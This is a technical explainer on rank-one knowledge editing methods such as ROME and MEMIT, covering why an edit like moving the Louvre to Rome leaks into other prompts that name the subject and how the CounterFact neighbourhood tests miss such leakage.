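# How rank-one fact edits leak into other prompts that mention the edited subject

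## How a rank-one edit changes one fact

Knowledge editing, or model editing, changes individual facts in a trained language model without retraining it. Facts go out of date, and retraining a large model to correct a handful of them costs too much. *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models* (Zhu, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an athlete breaking the marathon world record, after which only the record holder's name needs to change in the model.

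*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), one of the most popular of these methods. A ROME edit changes how a single weight matrix responds to the name of the fact's subject, so the new answer can also appear in response to other prompts that mention that name.

*Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) gives a standard example. The researchers used ROME to change "The Louvre is in Paris" to "The Louvre is in Rome" in GPT-2-medium, a model with 355 million parameters. The Louvre is the edited subject, "is in" is the relation, Rome is the new object and Paris is the old one. The new fact is deliberately false so that nobody can mistake the edit's effect for something the model learned in training. The edit worked, but once the text mentioned the Louvre,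 the edited model also completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome".

### Tokens, layers and the store inside an MLP

A language model such as GPT-2 predicts the next token of a text. A token is a word or a piece of one; GPT-2 splits the name "Pietro Mennea" into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Meng and colleagues did most of their work on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers and vectors of 1,600 numbers.

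Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part (multilayer perceptron, which many papers call the feed-forward layer). Each part takes the current vector at a token as input and adds its output to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a channel that passes information between layers. Whatever a layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it.

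Attention is the only part of the network that moves information between tokens, and in GPT models it moves information only from earlier tokens to later ones. The vector at the last token of "Louvre" can therefore depend on any text before the name, but not on the words "is in" that follow. The MLP processes each token separately. Its first matrix widens the vector, from 1,600 to 6,400 numbers in GPT-2 XL, and a simple nonlinear function acts on each number. A second matrix, W, reduces the result to 1,600 numbers, which are added to the residual stream. ROME edits only W, in one layer.

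The reason for choosing W is an analogy with a lookup table. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that the first matrix of an MLP holds a set of keys, each of which picks out a pattern in the text, and that the second holds a matching set of values. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and gave graduate students the passages that activated each key most strongly; the students found at least one recognisable pattern for every key. Meng and colleagues kept the analogy but drew the line elsewhere. For them the key is the entire vector of 6,400 numbers that enters W, and the value is the vector of 1,600 numbers that comes out. On this view W is a linear associative memory, an idea from the early 1970s: present it with the key k and it returns the value Wk. (Attention has "keys" and "values" as well, which have nothing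 to do with these.)

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to find where in the network a fact is retrieved. They ran GPT-2 XL on 1,000 statements that it completed correctly, then ran it again with random noise added to the tokens of the subject's name. The average probability of the right answer fell from 27.0% to about 8.5%. They then repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring one internal vector to its clean value. Restoring the vector at the last token of the subject, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half of the loss. MLP layers accounted for much more of the effect at that token than attention did. In some cases an earlier token mattered more, as with "Mitsubishi Electric", where the decisive token was in "Mitsubishi" and "Electric" had little effect.

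Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, later worked out what happens at that last token. In GPT-2 XL and in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, the early MLP layers add many attributes of the subject to the token's vector. When they translated the vector for "Roman Republic" back into words, the top-ranked words included "Augustus", "Caesar", "conquered" and "Rome". In later layers, attention at the end of the prompt extracts the attribute needed to complete it. They observed this extraction in about 70% of predictions. ROME makes its change at the subject's last token. If the Louvre follows the pattern, the vector there carries the museum's city along with its collection, its history and much else, whichever of these the sentence goes on to ask about.

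### Finding the key and the target vector

A ROME edit first needs the key that W uses to look up the Louvre. Meng and colleagues feed the model the subject's name several times, each time after a different short random text. At the chosen layer (the 18th in GPT-2 XL), they record the vector that enters W at the name's last token. This vector varies somewhat with the preceding words, so they average the results to get the subject key, k*. According to their appendix, they used 20 texts generated by the model, ten of 5 tokens and ten of 10, but their main text gives the number as 50. The averaging helps a little. With no preceding text, their overall score for edit quality dropped from 89.2 to 86.1, and using longer texts or more of them made almost no difference.

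Meng and colleagues define the key k* using text that ends at the subject, so k* does not depend on the relation. Later papers sometimes describe the key differently, as standing for a whole phrase such as "The president of USA is".

The relation comes in at the second step, which looks for the value that W ought to return. Here the weights stay frozen. Meng and colleagues replace the MLP's output at the last token of "Louvre" with a free vector z, let the model read on through "is in", and adjust z by gradient descent until "Rome" becomes a likely next word. Random preceding text goes in front of the prompt here too. The search runs for at most 20 steps, and the vector it ends on is the target vector, v*. In symbols, z is chosen to make this sum small:

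−log P("Rome" | "The Louvre is in") + λ · KL( P_z( · | "The Louvre is a") ‖ P( · | "The Louvre is a") )

The first term, which the method averages over the random texts, shrinks as "Rome" becomes more probable. Using this term alone would allow any vector that yields "Rome", whatever else that vector changed about the subject. The second term limits such damage. P is the unedited model's distribution over next words, and P_z is the distribution with z in place. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two differ and is zero when they are identical. The second term therefore adds a penalty, scaled by λ, when z changes the model's predictions about what kind of thing the Louvre is.

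Meng and colleagues saw the damage in their own samples and called it essence drift, "a nuanced form of bleedover" that they said was hard to detect with numbers and easier to spot by reading. After a ROME edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, GPT-2 XL described the game as "a standard for Microsoft Office". GPT-J, the larger model, still described it as a game after the same edit. When constrained fine-tuning, a rival method, was used to place Liberty Island in Scotland, the edited model also described the island as a university campus.

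ROME includes a penalty meant to keep an edit to one property of a subject from changing others. The penalty holds the model to its old predictions after only one prompt, "The Louvre is a", and doesn't directly limit changes to its answers to prompts about who designed the building or when it opened. The penalty's strength is also uncertain. The ROME appendix sets its weight, λ, to 100, while *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) lists 0.0625 as the default in the released code for GPT-J, a value 1,600 times smaller. Anyone who ran that code with its defaults probably tested a much weaker penalty than the appendix suggests.

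### Writing the pair into the matrix

What remains is to change W so that it returns v* when it receives k*. Meng and colleagues use a closed formula for this, with no further training:

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*) (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ( (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ k* )

W is the old matrix and W′ is the new one. The correction, v* − Wk*, is the difference between what W should return for the Louvre and what it returns now. The factor (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ is a row of 6,400 numbers that determines which keys receive the correction, and the denominator, a single number, sets the scale. When W′ is applied to k*, the fraction cancels and the output is Wk* plus the full correction, which equals v*. Any other key receives the same correction multiplied by a number that depends on how closely that key resembles k*.

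C is the second-moment matrix of the keys, the average of kkᵀ over a large sample. It shows which of a key's 6,400 numbers tend to be large together in ordinary text. Meng and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 keys, taken at all kinds of tokens, not only names, in randomly chosen Wikipedia articles. Multiplying k* by the inverse of C gives less weight to the features that the Louvre's key shares with keys in general and more to those that set it apart.

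The edit is called "rank-one" because the change it makes to the matrix W is one column of numbers multiplied by one row. In GPT-2 XL, W has 1,600 rows and 6,400 columns, so the column has 1,600 numbers and the row has 6,400. The edit can change all of W's weights, a little over ten million, but it can shift W's output along only one direction.

Many matrices would send k* to v*. The formula gives the one with the smallest total squared error over the old keys. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) describes this in terms of preservation and memorisation: the edit keeps the outputs for old keys as close as possible to what they were, while fitting the new pair exactly. Preservation is measured as an average over Wikipedia tokens. Very few of those tokens belong to the word "Louvre", so what W′ does at the Louvre's name in sentences about other things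 has almost no effect on the sum that the formula minimises.

W′ returns exactly v* for the averaged key, but an actual sentence may not produce that exact key. In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) found that this difference caused failures in the original code, which used the averaged key in some parts of the formula and the key from the plain prompt, with no text in front, in others. For some facts, the mismatch made the update so large that a single edit left the model repeating one word. Their corrected version, r-ROME, uses the averaged key throughout. In a run of 5,000 successive edits to GPT-J, r-ROME made the new object more probable than the old one for 97.9% of the edited facts, compared with 62.4% for the original code.

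*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) found that, for the facts whose edits had broken the model, the plain key lies far from the averaged one. Using the averaged key throughout kept the model from breaking, but the model often failed to give the edited answer when the test prompt had no text in front of it. Adding a random prefix to those prompts raised the success rate to 100% in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J.

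For most facts the procedure does what its inventors intended. Meng and colleagues tested 7,500 false facts in GPT-2 XL and found the new object more probable than the old one on essentially all of the edited prompts and on 96.4% of paraphrases. The edit also changes more than the object itself. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model generated text placing it "right across from St. Peter's Basilica". When the prompt asked only what the Eiffel Tower was, the model generated the answer that it was the symbol of Rome. Most readers would count the first answer as a success, since a tower in Rome must stand near something Roman. The second is harder to classify because the question had not mentioned location.

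### MEMIT and constrained fine-tuning

Two other methods appear beside ROME in most of the later experiments. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues designed as ROME's successor, spreads the edit over several neighbouring MLP layers (the 3rd to the 8th in GPT-J). It can insert thousands of facts at once because it fits the new pairs approximately, by least squares, while ROME requires an exact match. MEMIT's stated objective for finding the target has no essence-drift term. The looser fit changes little when editing a single fact in a single layer. Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli reported the same overall score, 92.3, for both methods on GPT-J.

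Constrained fine-tuning, or FT-L, trains one layer on the new fact by gradient descent and keeps every weight within a small fixed distance of its original value. The constraint comes from Zhu and colleagues. The version used in the editing experiments, which Meng and colleagues label FT+L, applies it to one MLP matrix. FT-L does not compute a subject key or a target vector. In GPT-2 XL, it made the new object more probable than the old one on 99.1% of edited prompts, almost as often as ROME, but on only 48.7% of paraphrases.

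## Why the edit responds to the name and not to the question

The update formula gives every key the same correction, scaled by how closely the key resembles k*. To find the exact scale, multiply W′ by an arbitrary key k. The first term gives the old output, Wk. In the second, (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk equals kᵀC⁻¹k* because C is symmetric, and dividing by the denominator leaves the fraction

r(k) = kᵀC⁻¹k* / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

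and the change in the matrix's output is

W′k − Wk = r(k) · (v* − Wk*)

The edit response r(k) is the fraction of the stored change v* − Wk* that a token with key k receives. It is 1 for the subject key k* and close to 0 for keys unlike it. It can also be negative, or exceed 1 when k is long and points the same way as k*.

This equation is exact for ROME because the layers below the edit keep their old weights, so the keys that enter W don't change. MEMIT edits several layers in a row, so the change in the first layer also shifts the keys that reach the others.

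The response is small in ordinary text. Since C is the average of kkᵀ, the average of r(k)² over the text used to estimate C is 1/(k*ᵀC⁻¹k*). Over the same text, kᵀC⁻¹k averages 6,400 in GPT-2 XL, because each key has 6,400 entries. If the Louvre's key has about this average value, a token of Wikipedia text typically receives about 1/√6,400, or 1/80, of the stored change.

Names of other subjects mostly receive little of the edit as well. In *Knowledge in Superposition*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) derived the same coefficient and computed it for every pair among 128 subjects in eleven open models. The values clustered around zero, more tightly in larger models, with a few large exceptions. In the first layer of GPT-J, the coefficient was 1.00 both for "Vladimir Mayakovsky" and "Vladimir Bukovsky" and for "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1". Hu and colleagues think such pairs are related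 in meaning. A simpler explanation may be that the names in each pair share a last token, which is probable because they end in the same characters. In the first layer, a token's vector has taken in little of the surrounding text. ROME edits a later layer, where names have had more chance to become distinct.

### The question comes after the name

For a model that reads from left to right, the formula leads to a short argument:

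1. The vector at a token depends only on that token and the text before it.
2. "The Louvre is in" and "The Louvre was designed by" are the same text up to the end of "Louvre". W therefore receives the same key there in both prompts.
3. The vector that the edit adds depends only on the key.

The edit therefore adds the same vector at "Louvre" whether the words that follow are about the museum's city or its architect.

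Dong, Shen and Xia (2025), in *MEMIT-Merge*, used MEMIT to insert batches of false facts from two datasets they built. In one, all 100 facts were about John Smith, in sentences of the form "John Smith's father is Bob". The other had the same relations and new objects, but a different subject for each fact. The average distance between the keys in a John Smith batch was exactly 0, whatever the relations. MEMIT then needs a matrix that maps one key to several different vectors, which is impossible. Success dropped sharply with only two facts in a batch and fell below 50% with ten. With 100, GPT-J gave the new answer for 27% of the facts about John Smith, compared with 100% when the subjects differed. Constrained fine-tuning, which uses no subject key, did about as well on John Smith (52%) as on the varied subjects (47%).

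The vector at "Louvre" is also the same for both prompts in every layer above the edited one, because no layer can use text that comes after the name. The prompts first differ at the word after the name, so the model can treat the two questions differently only from that word on, through what attention copies from "Louvre" and what later layers do with the copy.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Relation Also Knows*, looked for where a model processes the relation. They repeated the causal tracing of Meng and colleagues on 1,000 facts, but put the noise on the words of the relation and left the subject's name clean. In GPT-2 XL, restoring clean outputs at the last token of the relation raised the probability of the right answer by 2.23 percentage points on average, compared with 0.04 points at the last token of the name. Words that fit the relation kept accumulating at the end of the prompt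 until about layer 36 of 48. ROME makes its change at layer 18, at the last token of the name, which usually comes before the relation and so can't carry information about it.

This argument shows that an edit at this point could change the subject's other relationships. Liu and colleagues infer that it tends to change them, whatever they are, which is a stronger claim than the argument alone supports. Later layers receive the same added vector for every question, but they need not turn it into the same answer. The vector might make "Rome" likely only when a later token extracts a location, or whenever a later token attends to the name at all. ROME's search for the target vector scores candidates almost entirely on the prompt "The Louvre is in", where both kinds of vector do equally well. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how often leakage happens.

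Dong and colleagues' remedy for the John Smith problem shows that later layers can do some of this sorting. Their method, MEMIT-Merge, replaces the separate target vectors with a single one that is optimized to produce the right new object for every fact in the batch. With 100 facts about John Smith, Llama-3-8B gave the new answer for 71% of them, up from 38% with ordinary MEMIT. In GPT-J the figure rose from 27% to 51%. The subject key and the target vector were the same for all 100 facts, so the model could only use the rest of the sentence to determine which answer to give. However, MEMIT-Merge optimizes its target vector over many relations at once, while ROME optimizes its target over one.

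The edit also affects some longer names that begin with the edited one. In "The Louvre Abu Dhabi is in", the key at "Louvre" is the same as in "The Louvre is in", because "Abu Dhabi" comes after it and cannot affect it. The edit therefore adds its full vector there, although the sentence is about a different museum in a different country.

### An example with invented numbers

To compare sizes in a simple case, suppose that C is the identity matrix and every key has length 1. The edit response is then the dot product of k and k*, which is the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose also that the key of the Musée d'Orsay, another Paris museum, has a response of 0.1 to the Louvre edit.

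Attention carries the new answer from the name to the end of the prompt by taking a weighted sum over earlier tokens. The share of the added vector that reaches the last token is each name's attention weight times its edit response, summed over the names in the text. If the last token's attention weight is 0.3 on the subject that the prompt asks about and 0.1 on a name that appeared earlier, the share is 0.3 times the subject's edit response plus 0.1 times the earlier name's.

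| Prompt | Through "Louvre" | Through "Orsay" | Total share |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Louvre was designed by" | 0.3 × 1 | none | 0.30 |
| "The Musée d'Orsay is in" | none | 0.3 × 0.1 | 0.03 |
| "The Louvre is a museum. The Musée d'Orsay is in" | 0.1 × 1 | 0.3 × 0.1 | 0.13 |

These numbers are illustrative, not measured from a model. The question about the architect receives 0.30, the same as the edited question "The Louvre is in" would. If the model answers "Rome" there too, the edit has changed an unrelated property of the edited subject, which is called same-subject leakage. The Orsay on its own receives 0.03, a tenth as much. Putting one sentence about the Louvre before it raises this to 0.13, and most of the 0.13 comes from the mention of the Louvre, not from any similarity between the museums. A wrong answer that arises this way is called mention leakage.

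Whether a given share of the edit changes the answer depends on how strongly the model favoured the old answer. If a share of 0.1 is enough to turn "Paris" into "Rome", the model places the Orsay in Rome whenever the prompt mentions the Louvre first. If it takes 0.2, the model still places the Orsay in Paris.

The toy case is a simplification. Real models have many attention heads in many layers, and each head copies only part of a token's vector. The weights 0.3 and 0.1 are fixed here, but a real edit can change how much attention the name receives. The Orsay's key would also shift slightly when the Louvre comes before it in the prompt.

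### When the text before the name changes

The two prompts compared above begin identically, but many questions put the relation before the name. In "The architect of the Louvre was", attention can carry "architect" into the key at "Louvre", so in principle the edit could respond differently to a question about the architect than to one about the city.

Liu and colleagues' measurements suggest that little of this happens. They added noise to relation words on both sides of the name, and restoring clean outputs gained only 0.03 points at the words in front of the name and 0.04 at its last token, in both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Some of the 1,000 prompts probably had no relation words in front of the name, which would lower the average there. The gap to the end of the prompt is still very large, at 2.23 points in GPT-2 XL and 3.15 in GPT-J.

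Other kinds of preceding text can move the key much further. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Keys to Robust Edits*, measured this in the fifth layer of LLaMA-2, using 100 facts. They divided the new key's similarity to the original key by the original key's similarity to itself, which is essentially the edit response. When they put 512 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text before the prompt, this ratio fell from 1 to between 0.2 and 0.9. It fell further when they rephrased the name, such as "Republic of Slovenia" for "Slovenia", or reordered its tokens. The ratio was then mostly below 0.4 and sometimes no higher than for a random key.

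They also tested whether ROME edits survived the same changes. The table gives the share of LLaMA-2 7B's answers in which the new object was the most probable next word. It shows both results where Yan and colleagues ran two sets of variants.

| Change to the prompt | Similarity to the original key | ROME success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100% |
| 512 unrelated tokens in front | 0.2 to 0.9 | 89.8% |
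| Rephrased name | mostly below 0.4 | 61.0% and 62.6% |
| Shuffled name | mostly below 0.4 | 13.0% and 13.7% |

An edit evidently doesn't need the full response to produce the new object. After 512 words or word-pieces of irrelevant text, many names must have received only part of the stored change, yet the edit still worked about nine times in ten. One likely reason is that the stored change is large. Yan and colleagues found that the vectors ROME writes into LLaMA-2 are much longer than the ones they replace, and a modest fraction of a long vector can be enough. This helps the edit work in new contexts, but it also means the edit can leak without a perfect match between keys.

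The key for a subject varies with the text before the name, so the edit adds the same vector "whatever is asked" only when that text is the same. But most of the variation in the response that Yan and colleagues measured has nothing to do with the question. A long passage about something else before the name weakens the response for every question about the Louvre, including the one the edit was meant to answer.

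The reverse failure also occurs, when unrelated text produces a key close to the subject's. Yan and colleagues searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia for keys close to their subjects' keys, excluding passages that contained the subject. The closest match for Michael Jordan was a passage ending "career assists. Kobe", and for the BMW Z3 it was one ending with the Toyota Celica. Yan and colleagues did not divide the published scores by the subject's own score, so the scores do not translate into edit responses. The matches do suggest that the exceptions are things of the same kind as the subject, such as another basketball player or another sports car.

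### Models that read in both directions

The argument starts from the premise that a token depends only on the text to its left, which is true of GPT-style models but not of all language models. Masked diffusion models fill in hidden words anywhere in a text, and their attention runs in both directions, so "was designed by" can affect the key at "Louvre" even though it comes afterwards.

In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) restricted what the subject's tokens could attend to in the first layer, working mainly with LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. The layer kept 84% of its effect on factual recall when those tokens could attend only to the words of the relation, but 21% when they could attend only to one another. They found that the early MLP layers then look up the fact with a key that combines the subject and the wording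 of the question.

They also measured the edit response, which they call trigger strength, as the highest value at any token of the test prompt. For edits made with a single forward key, it averaged about 0.61 on paraphrases of the edited sentence. Prompts about other subjects received 0.03. In GPT-2 XL, a paraphrase that changed only the words after the name would leave the response exactly the same. If rewording a question lowers the response by well over a third, asking about a different property might lower it further, which would give diffusion models some built-in protection against same-subject leakage. But this is a guess based on paraphrases, and a response of 0.6 might still be enough to cause leakage.

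Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, with left-to-right models of the same size. In both kinds of model, editing worked best at the last token of the subject, in the early to middle layers. Causal tracing showed a weaker, more spread-out peak there in the diffusion models.

### Names and descriptions

If the edit responds to a name, it should fail when a prompt identifies the subject in some other way. "The famous museum with the glass pyramid" describes the Louvre, but none of its tokens would normally produce the Louvre's subject key. The edit's response at each token should therefore be near zero, and the model should answer as if it had not been edited.

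In informal trials in 2022, mostly on GPT-2 with some on GPT-J, ROME edits generally changed the model's output only when the prompt named the edited subject. After one edit changed the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English, the model answered English when the prompt contained her name, but still answered French when the prompt identified her only through a film she had appeared in. Another edit moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, with no visible effect on prompts that left out the tower's name. The model wrote about the Colosseum when asked about Rome, and still placed the tower in Paris when asked about Paris.

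The separation wasn't perfect. After an edit that made Jeff Bezos a French speaker, every prompt with his name gave French, but replacing the name with "founder of Amazon" gave an unclear result. The test used a handful of hand-written prompts, and small changes in wording often changed the outcome, so the results illustrate the mechanism but don't measure how reliable it is.

Meng and colleagues had already noted one case of the same limit, in which an edit to "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" leaves "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" unchanged, so changing both takes two edits. In the second sentence, the name comes too late to influence the answer. Guo and colleagues measured the equivalent failure in LLaDA-8B, which occurs even though the model's attention can run in both directions. With a single forward key, the response to questions that named the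 new object and asked for the subject was only 0.08.

In another of the 2022 trials, an edit that changed the model's answer about what cheese is made from had no effect on its answer for "fromage", the French word for cheese. The edit did shift the probabilities for "cheddar", "feta" and "gouda", and it changed the answer itself for some cheeses.

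## What the standard neighbourhood tests measure and miss

An edit is specific if it leaves everything else the model says unchanged. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, call this property locality. They measure it as the share of prompts unrelated to the edit on which the edited model makes the same prediction as before. Nobody can run every unrelated prompt, so the result depends on which ones the testers choose. After the Louvre edit, "Rome" could wrongly appear in answers to three kinds of prompt:

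| What the prompt asks about | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Another subject, same relation | "The Eiffel Tower is in" | Paris |
| Another property of the edited subject | "The Louvre's most famous painting is the" | Mona Lisa |
| Another subject, after a mention of the edited one | "The Louvre is a museum. The Eiffel Tower is in" | Paris |

If the model gave "Rome" as the name of the painting, that would be same-subject leakage. If it gave "Rome" as the tower's location only when the prompt had already mentioned the Louvre, that would be mention leakage.

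An edit that moves the Louvre to Rome should also change some of its other properties, such as its country. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) therefore lists by hand, for each relation, the relations that depend on it. Changing a person's mother can change their siblings, aunts and uncles, so the test for unwanted changes leaves those relations out and covers the rest. By that rule, a change in the Louvre's country would not count against the edit, but a change in its most famous painting would.

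### Rival names

Researchers have given these failures several names. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues call the effects of mentioning the Louvre "loud facts". Wang, Tang and colleagues use "specificity failure" for both same-subject and mention leakage in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025). In their examples, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in New York also places the Pyramids there and gives "New York" as the tower's colour.

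*Relation Also Knows* (Liu and colleagues) calls same-subject leakage "over-generalizing". For example, editing a model to say that the footballer Marco Reus is a British citizen also changes its answer about his wife. A later paper by several of the same researchers, *Causal Path Alignment* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), calls this "subject-dominant memory interference".

| Where the wrong answer appears | Names for the failure | Names for the test or score |
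|---|---|---|
| Another subject, edited one not mentioned | bleedover | Neighbourhood Score, S-Specificity |
| Another property of the edited subject | over-generalizing, subject-dominant memory interference, specificity failure | Relation Specificity, R-Specificity, Relation Score, Other Relations |
| Another subject, edited one mentioned earlier | loud facts, specificity failure | CounterFact+, Distract Neighbourhood |

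When a paper reports a single figure for "specificity" on CounterFact, it usually means the Neighbourhood Score.

### How CounterFact builds its neighbourhood prompts

CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts improved on zsRE, an older benchmark that pairs each edit with a randomly chosen question. One zsRE record pairs an edit to the year the Panzer 58 tank entered service with a question about when the Wave Hill walk-off, an Australian strike, ended. The edit is unlikely to affect that answer. When Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL by ordinary fine-tuning, with no limit on how far the weights could move, accuracy on zsRE's unrelated questions fell only from 24.2% to 23.2%. On CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts, the score for the same method fell from 78.1% to 40.4%.

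Each CounterFact record starts from a true fact in ParaRel, a collection of facts with hand-written sentence templates for each relation. The first record changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. Meng and colleagues then searched Wikidata, a public database of facts, for other subjects with the same relation and old object, in this case other native speakers of French. They put those names into the templates and sampled ten of the resulting prompts. Darrieux's ten include "The mother tongue of Léon Blum is", "The native language of Montesquieu is" and "Maurice Genevoix, speaker of". Three of the ten are about the politician François Bayrou.

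Meng and colleagues chose neighbours this way because they expected such subjects to lie close to the edited one inside the model, where an edit is more likely to affect them. The Darrieux record fits that reasoning only loosely, because her neighbours are mostly politicians and writers, and none is an actor. The keys closest to a subject's own seem to belong to subjects of the same kind, so another French film star might have been a harder test than Montesquieu.

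### Two scores and what they leave out

Meng and colleagues compute two numbers from these prompts. Write P\* for the edited model's probabilities:

- The Neighbourhood Score is the share of neighbourhood prompts on which P\*(old object) > P\*(new object).
- The Neighbourhood Magnitude is the average of P\*(old object) − P\*(new object).

For "The native language of Montesquieu is", the edited model passes if it assigns a higher probability to "French" than to "English", however small the difference. Wang and colleagues use the name Neighbourhood Magnitude for a slightly different measure, the average probability of the old object alone.

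Even unedited models score below 100%. GPT-2 XL already gives the new object a higher probability than the correct one on about 22% of the prompts, so its Neighbourhood Score is 78.1%. A ROME edit lowers the score to 75.4% and the magnitude from 5.0 to 4.2 percentage points.

Each neighbourhood prompt asks about a subject other than the edited one, so the edited subject's name can appear only by accident, as it would if a record about the Louvre included the Louvre Pyramid as a neighbour. CounterFact therefore measures specificity almost entirely on text where the edit response is small, and it can't detect either kind of leakage that depends on the name.

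The scores also compare the probabilities of only two words, the old object and the new one. Wang and colleagues found that unedited GPT-J gave the old object an average probability of 6.18% on neighbourhood prompts, so most of the probability usually goes to other words. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues noticed that, after the edit, mentioning the Louvre also raised the model's scores for words related to Rome, such as "Vatican". Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.30, "Rome" 0.05 and "Vatican" 0.001, and an edit raises "Vatican" to 0.20 while all other words shrink in proportion. "Paris" drops to 0.24 and "Rome" to 0.04. The prompt still passes because "Paris" remains more probable than "Rome", and its magnitude falls only from 0.25 to 0.20, although one completion in five is now "Vatican".

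Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues proposed a third measure, the Neighbourhood KL Divergence, which compares the whole distribution before the edit, P, with the one after it:

NKL = Σ P(w) · log( P(w) / P\*(w) ), summed over every word w in the vocabulary

In the invented example this comes to about 0.22. On CounterFact's ordinary prompts, the measure showed no large hidden effect of ROME. ROME changed the distribution about a fifth as much as constrained fine-tuning did in GPT-2 XL, and about as much in GPT-J. Putting the edited sentence before the prompt made ROME's figure for GPT-2 XL about twenty times larger. Leaving out the subject's name therefore seems the more serious of the two gaps.

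### An editor that only detects the name

A hypothetical editing method could add a single rule to GPT-2 XL that makes it answer "Rome" whenever the text contains "Louvre" and otherwise leaves the model unchanged. The rule detects the name but doesn't check whether the prompt asks about location, so the model would also answer "Rome" to a question about the museum's paintings.

The name detector would still do very well on CounterFact. It would give the new object on every edited prompt and every paraphrase, since the paraphrases reword the relation but keep the name. Its Neighbourhood Score would stay at the unedited model's 78.1%. Meng and colleagues' overall score is the harmonic mean of these three results, which would be 91.5 for the name detector. ROME scored 89.2. On GPT-J, the name detector would score 93.6, compared with ROME's 91.5.

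CounterFact has two further measures, fluency and consistency, which the overall score leaves out. Both use longer texts that the edited model generates. Fluency is the entropy of the two- and three-word sequences in the text, which falls when the text repeats itself. It would expose a crude detector that output "Rome Rome Rome". After ordinary fine-tuning, GPT-J generated text saying that a musician's parents were from "Frankfurt Frankfurt Frankfurt", and fluency dropped from 621.8 to 387.8. But a detector that output "Rome" once and then let the model continue would lower fluency very little, because fluency doesn't measure whether the text is true.

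People can notice damage that the entropy-based fluency score doesn't detect. Meng and colleagues asked 15 volunteers to compare texts from models edited with ROME and with constrained fine-tuning. The volunteers tended to find the ROME texts less fluent, although the two methods scored almost the same on GPT-2 XL (621.9 and 621.4). After an edit that made Ivan Gudelj a baseball outfielder, one ROME text contained the phrase "The outfielder was the outfielder who signed with the Marlins".

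Consistency compares the generated text with Wikipedia articles about subjects for which the new object is the true answer, which for the Louvre edit would be things in Rome. It is the cosine similarity between the two texts' word counts, with rarer words weighted more heavily. The detector that writes "Rome" once would raise consistency only a little, while ROME raises it from 31.9 to 41.9 in GPT-2 XL. So consistency could show that the detector's edit is shallower than ROME's, but not that the detector's edit leaks.

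Leakage can raise the consistency score. The prompts for Darrieux include "Danielle Darrieux was born in", which concerns a property other than the edited one. If the edited model answers "London" and goes on to describe an English childhood, its text will probably share more words with articles about native English speakers, which raises the score. Meng and colleagues reasonably wanted to distinguish a deep change, which should have consequences, from mere repetition of the new word. After they changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the ROME-edited model described him as working with "a fellow physician" and as the inventor of the first vaccine. A career in medicine makes physician colleagues likely but doesn't imply the vaccine, and word counts can't distinguish the likely consequence from the unsupported claim.

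*Causal Path Alignment* gives a formal definition that describes this detector well. An edit has taken a "subject-dominant shortcut" if

P\*(new object | subject, relation) ≈ P\*(new object | subject)

or in other words, if the relation has almost no effect on how probable the new object is. For the name detector the two sides are exactly equal.

Some edited models come fairly close to this. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that standard tests lack negative examples, which are prompts that contain the subject but should not produce the new object. They added "not" to the end of the edited prompts, as in "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", and tested nine methods, including MEMIT but not ROME. After CounterFact edits with MEMIT, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced the new object on 98.2% of the original prompts and 69.4% of the negated ones.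 This fits the argument from reading order, since "not" comes after the name.

Three things weaken this result as evidence. The main comparison gives no figures for the unedited models, which might also complete "is not" with "English" because that would be true. On Wiki-Counterfact, another set of false facts, the figure for negated prompts was only 6.2%. Each model had also received 2,000 edits, in batches of 100, so the results may include damage that a single edit would not cause.

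In a second test in the same study, Liu, Xu and colleagues avoided the difficulty with "not" by asking the edited models whether the new fact was true or false, so the right answer did not contain the new object. After MEMIT edits, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the new object on 93.4% of the ordinary CounterFact prompts, but judged only 37.3% of the new facts correctly. A name detector would get none of the true-or-false questions right, because it would answer with the new object, such as "English", instead of "true".

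### What a good neighbourhood score establishes

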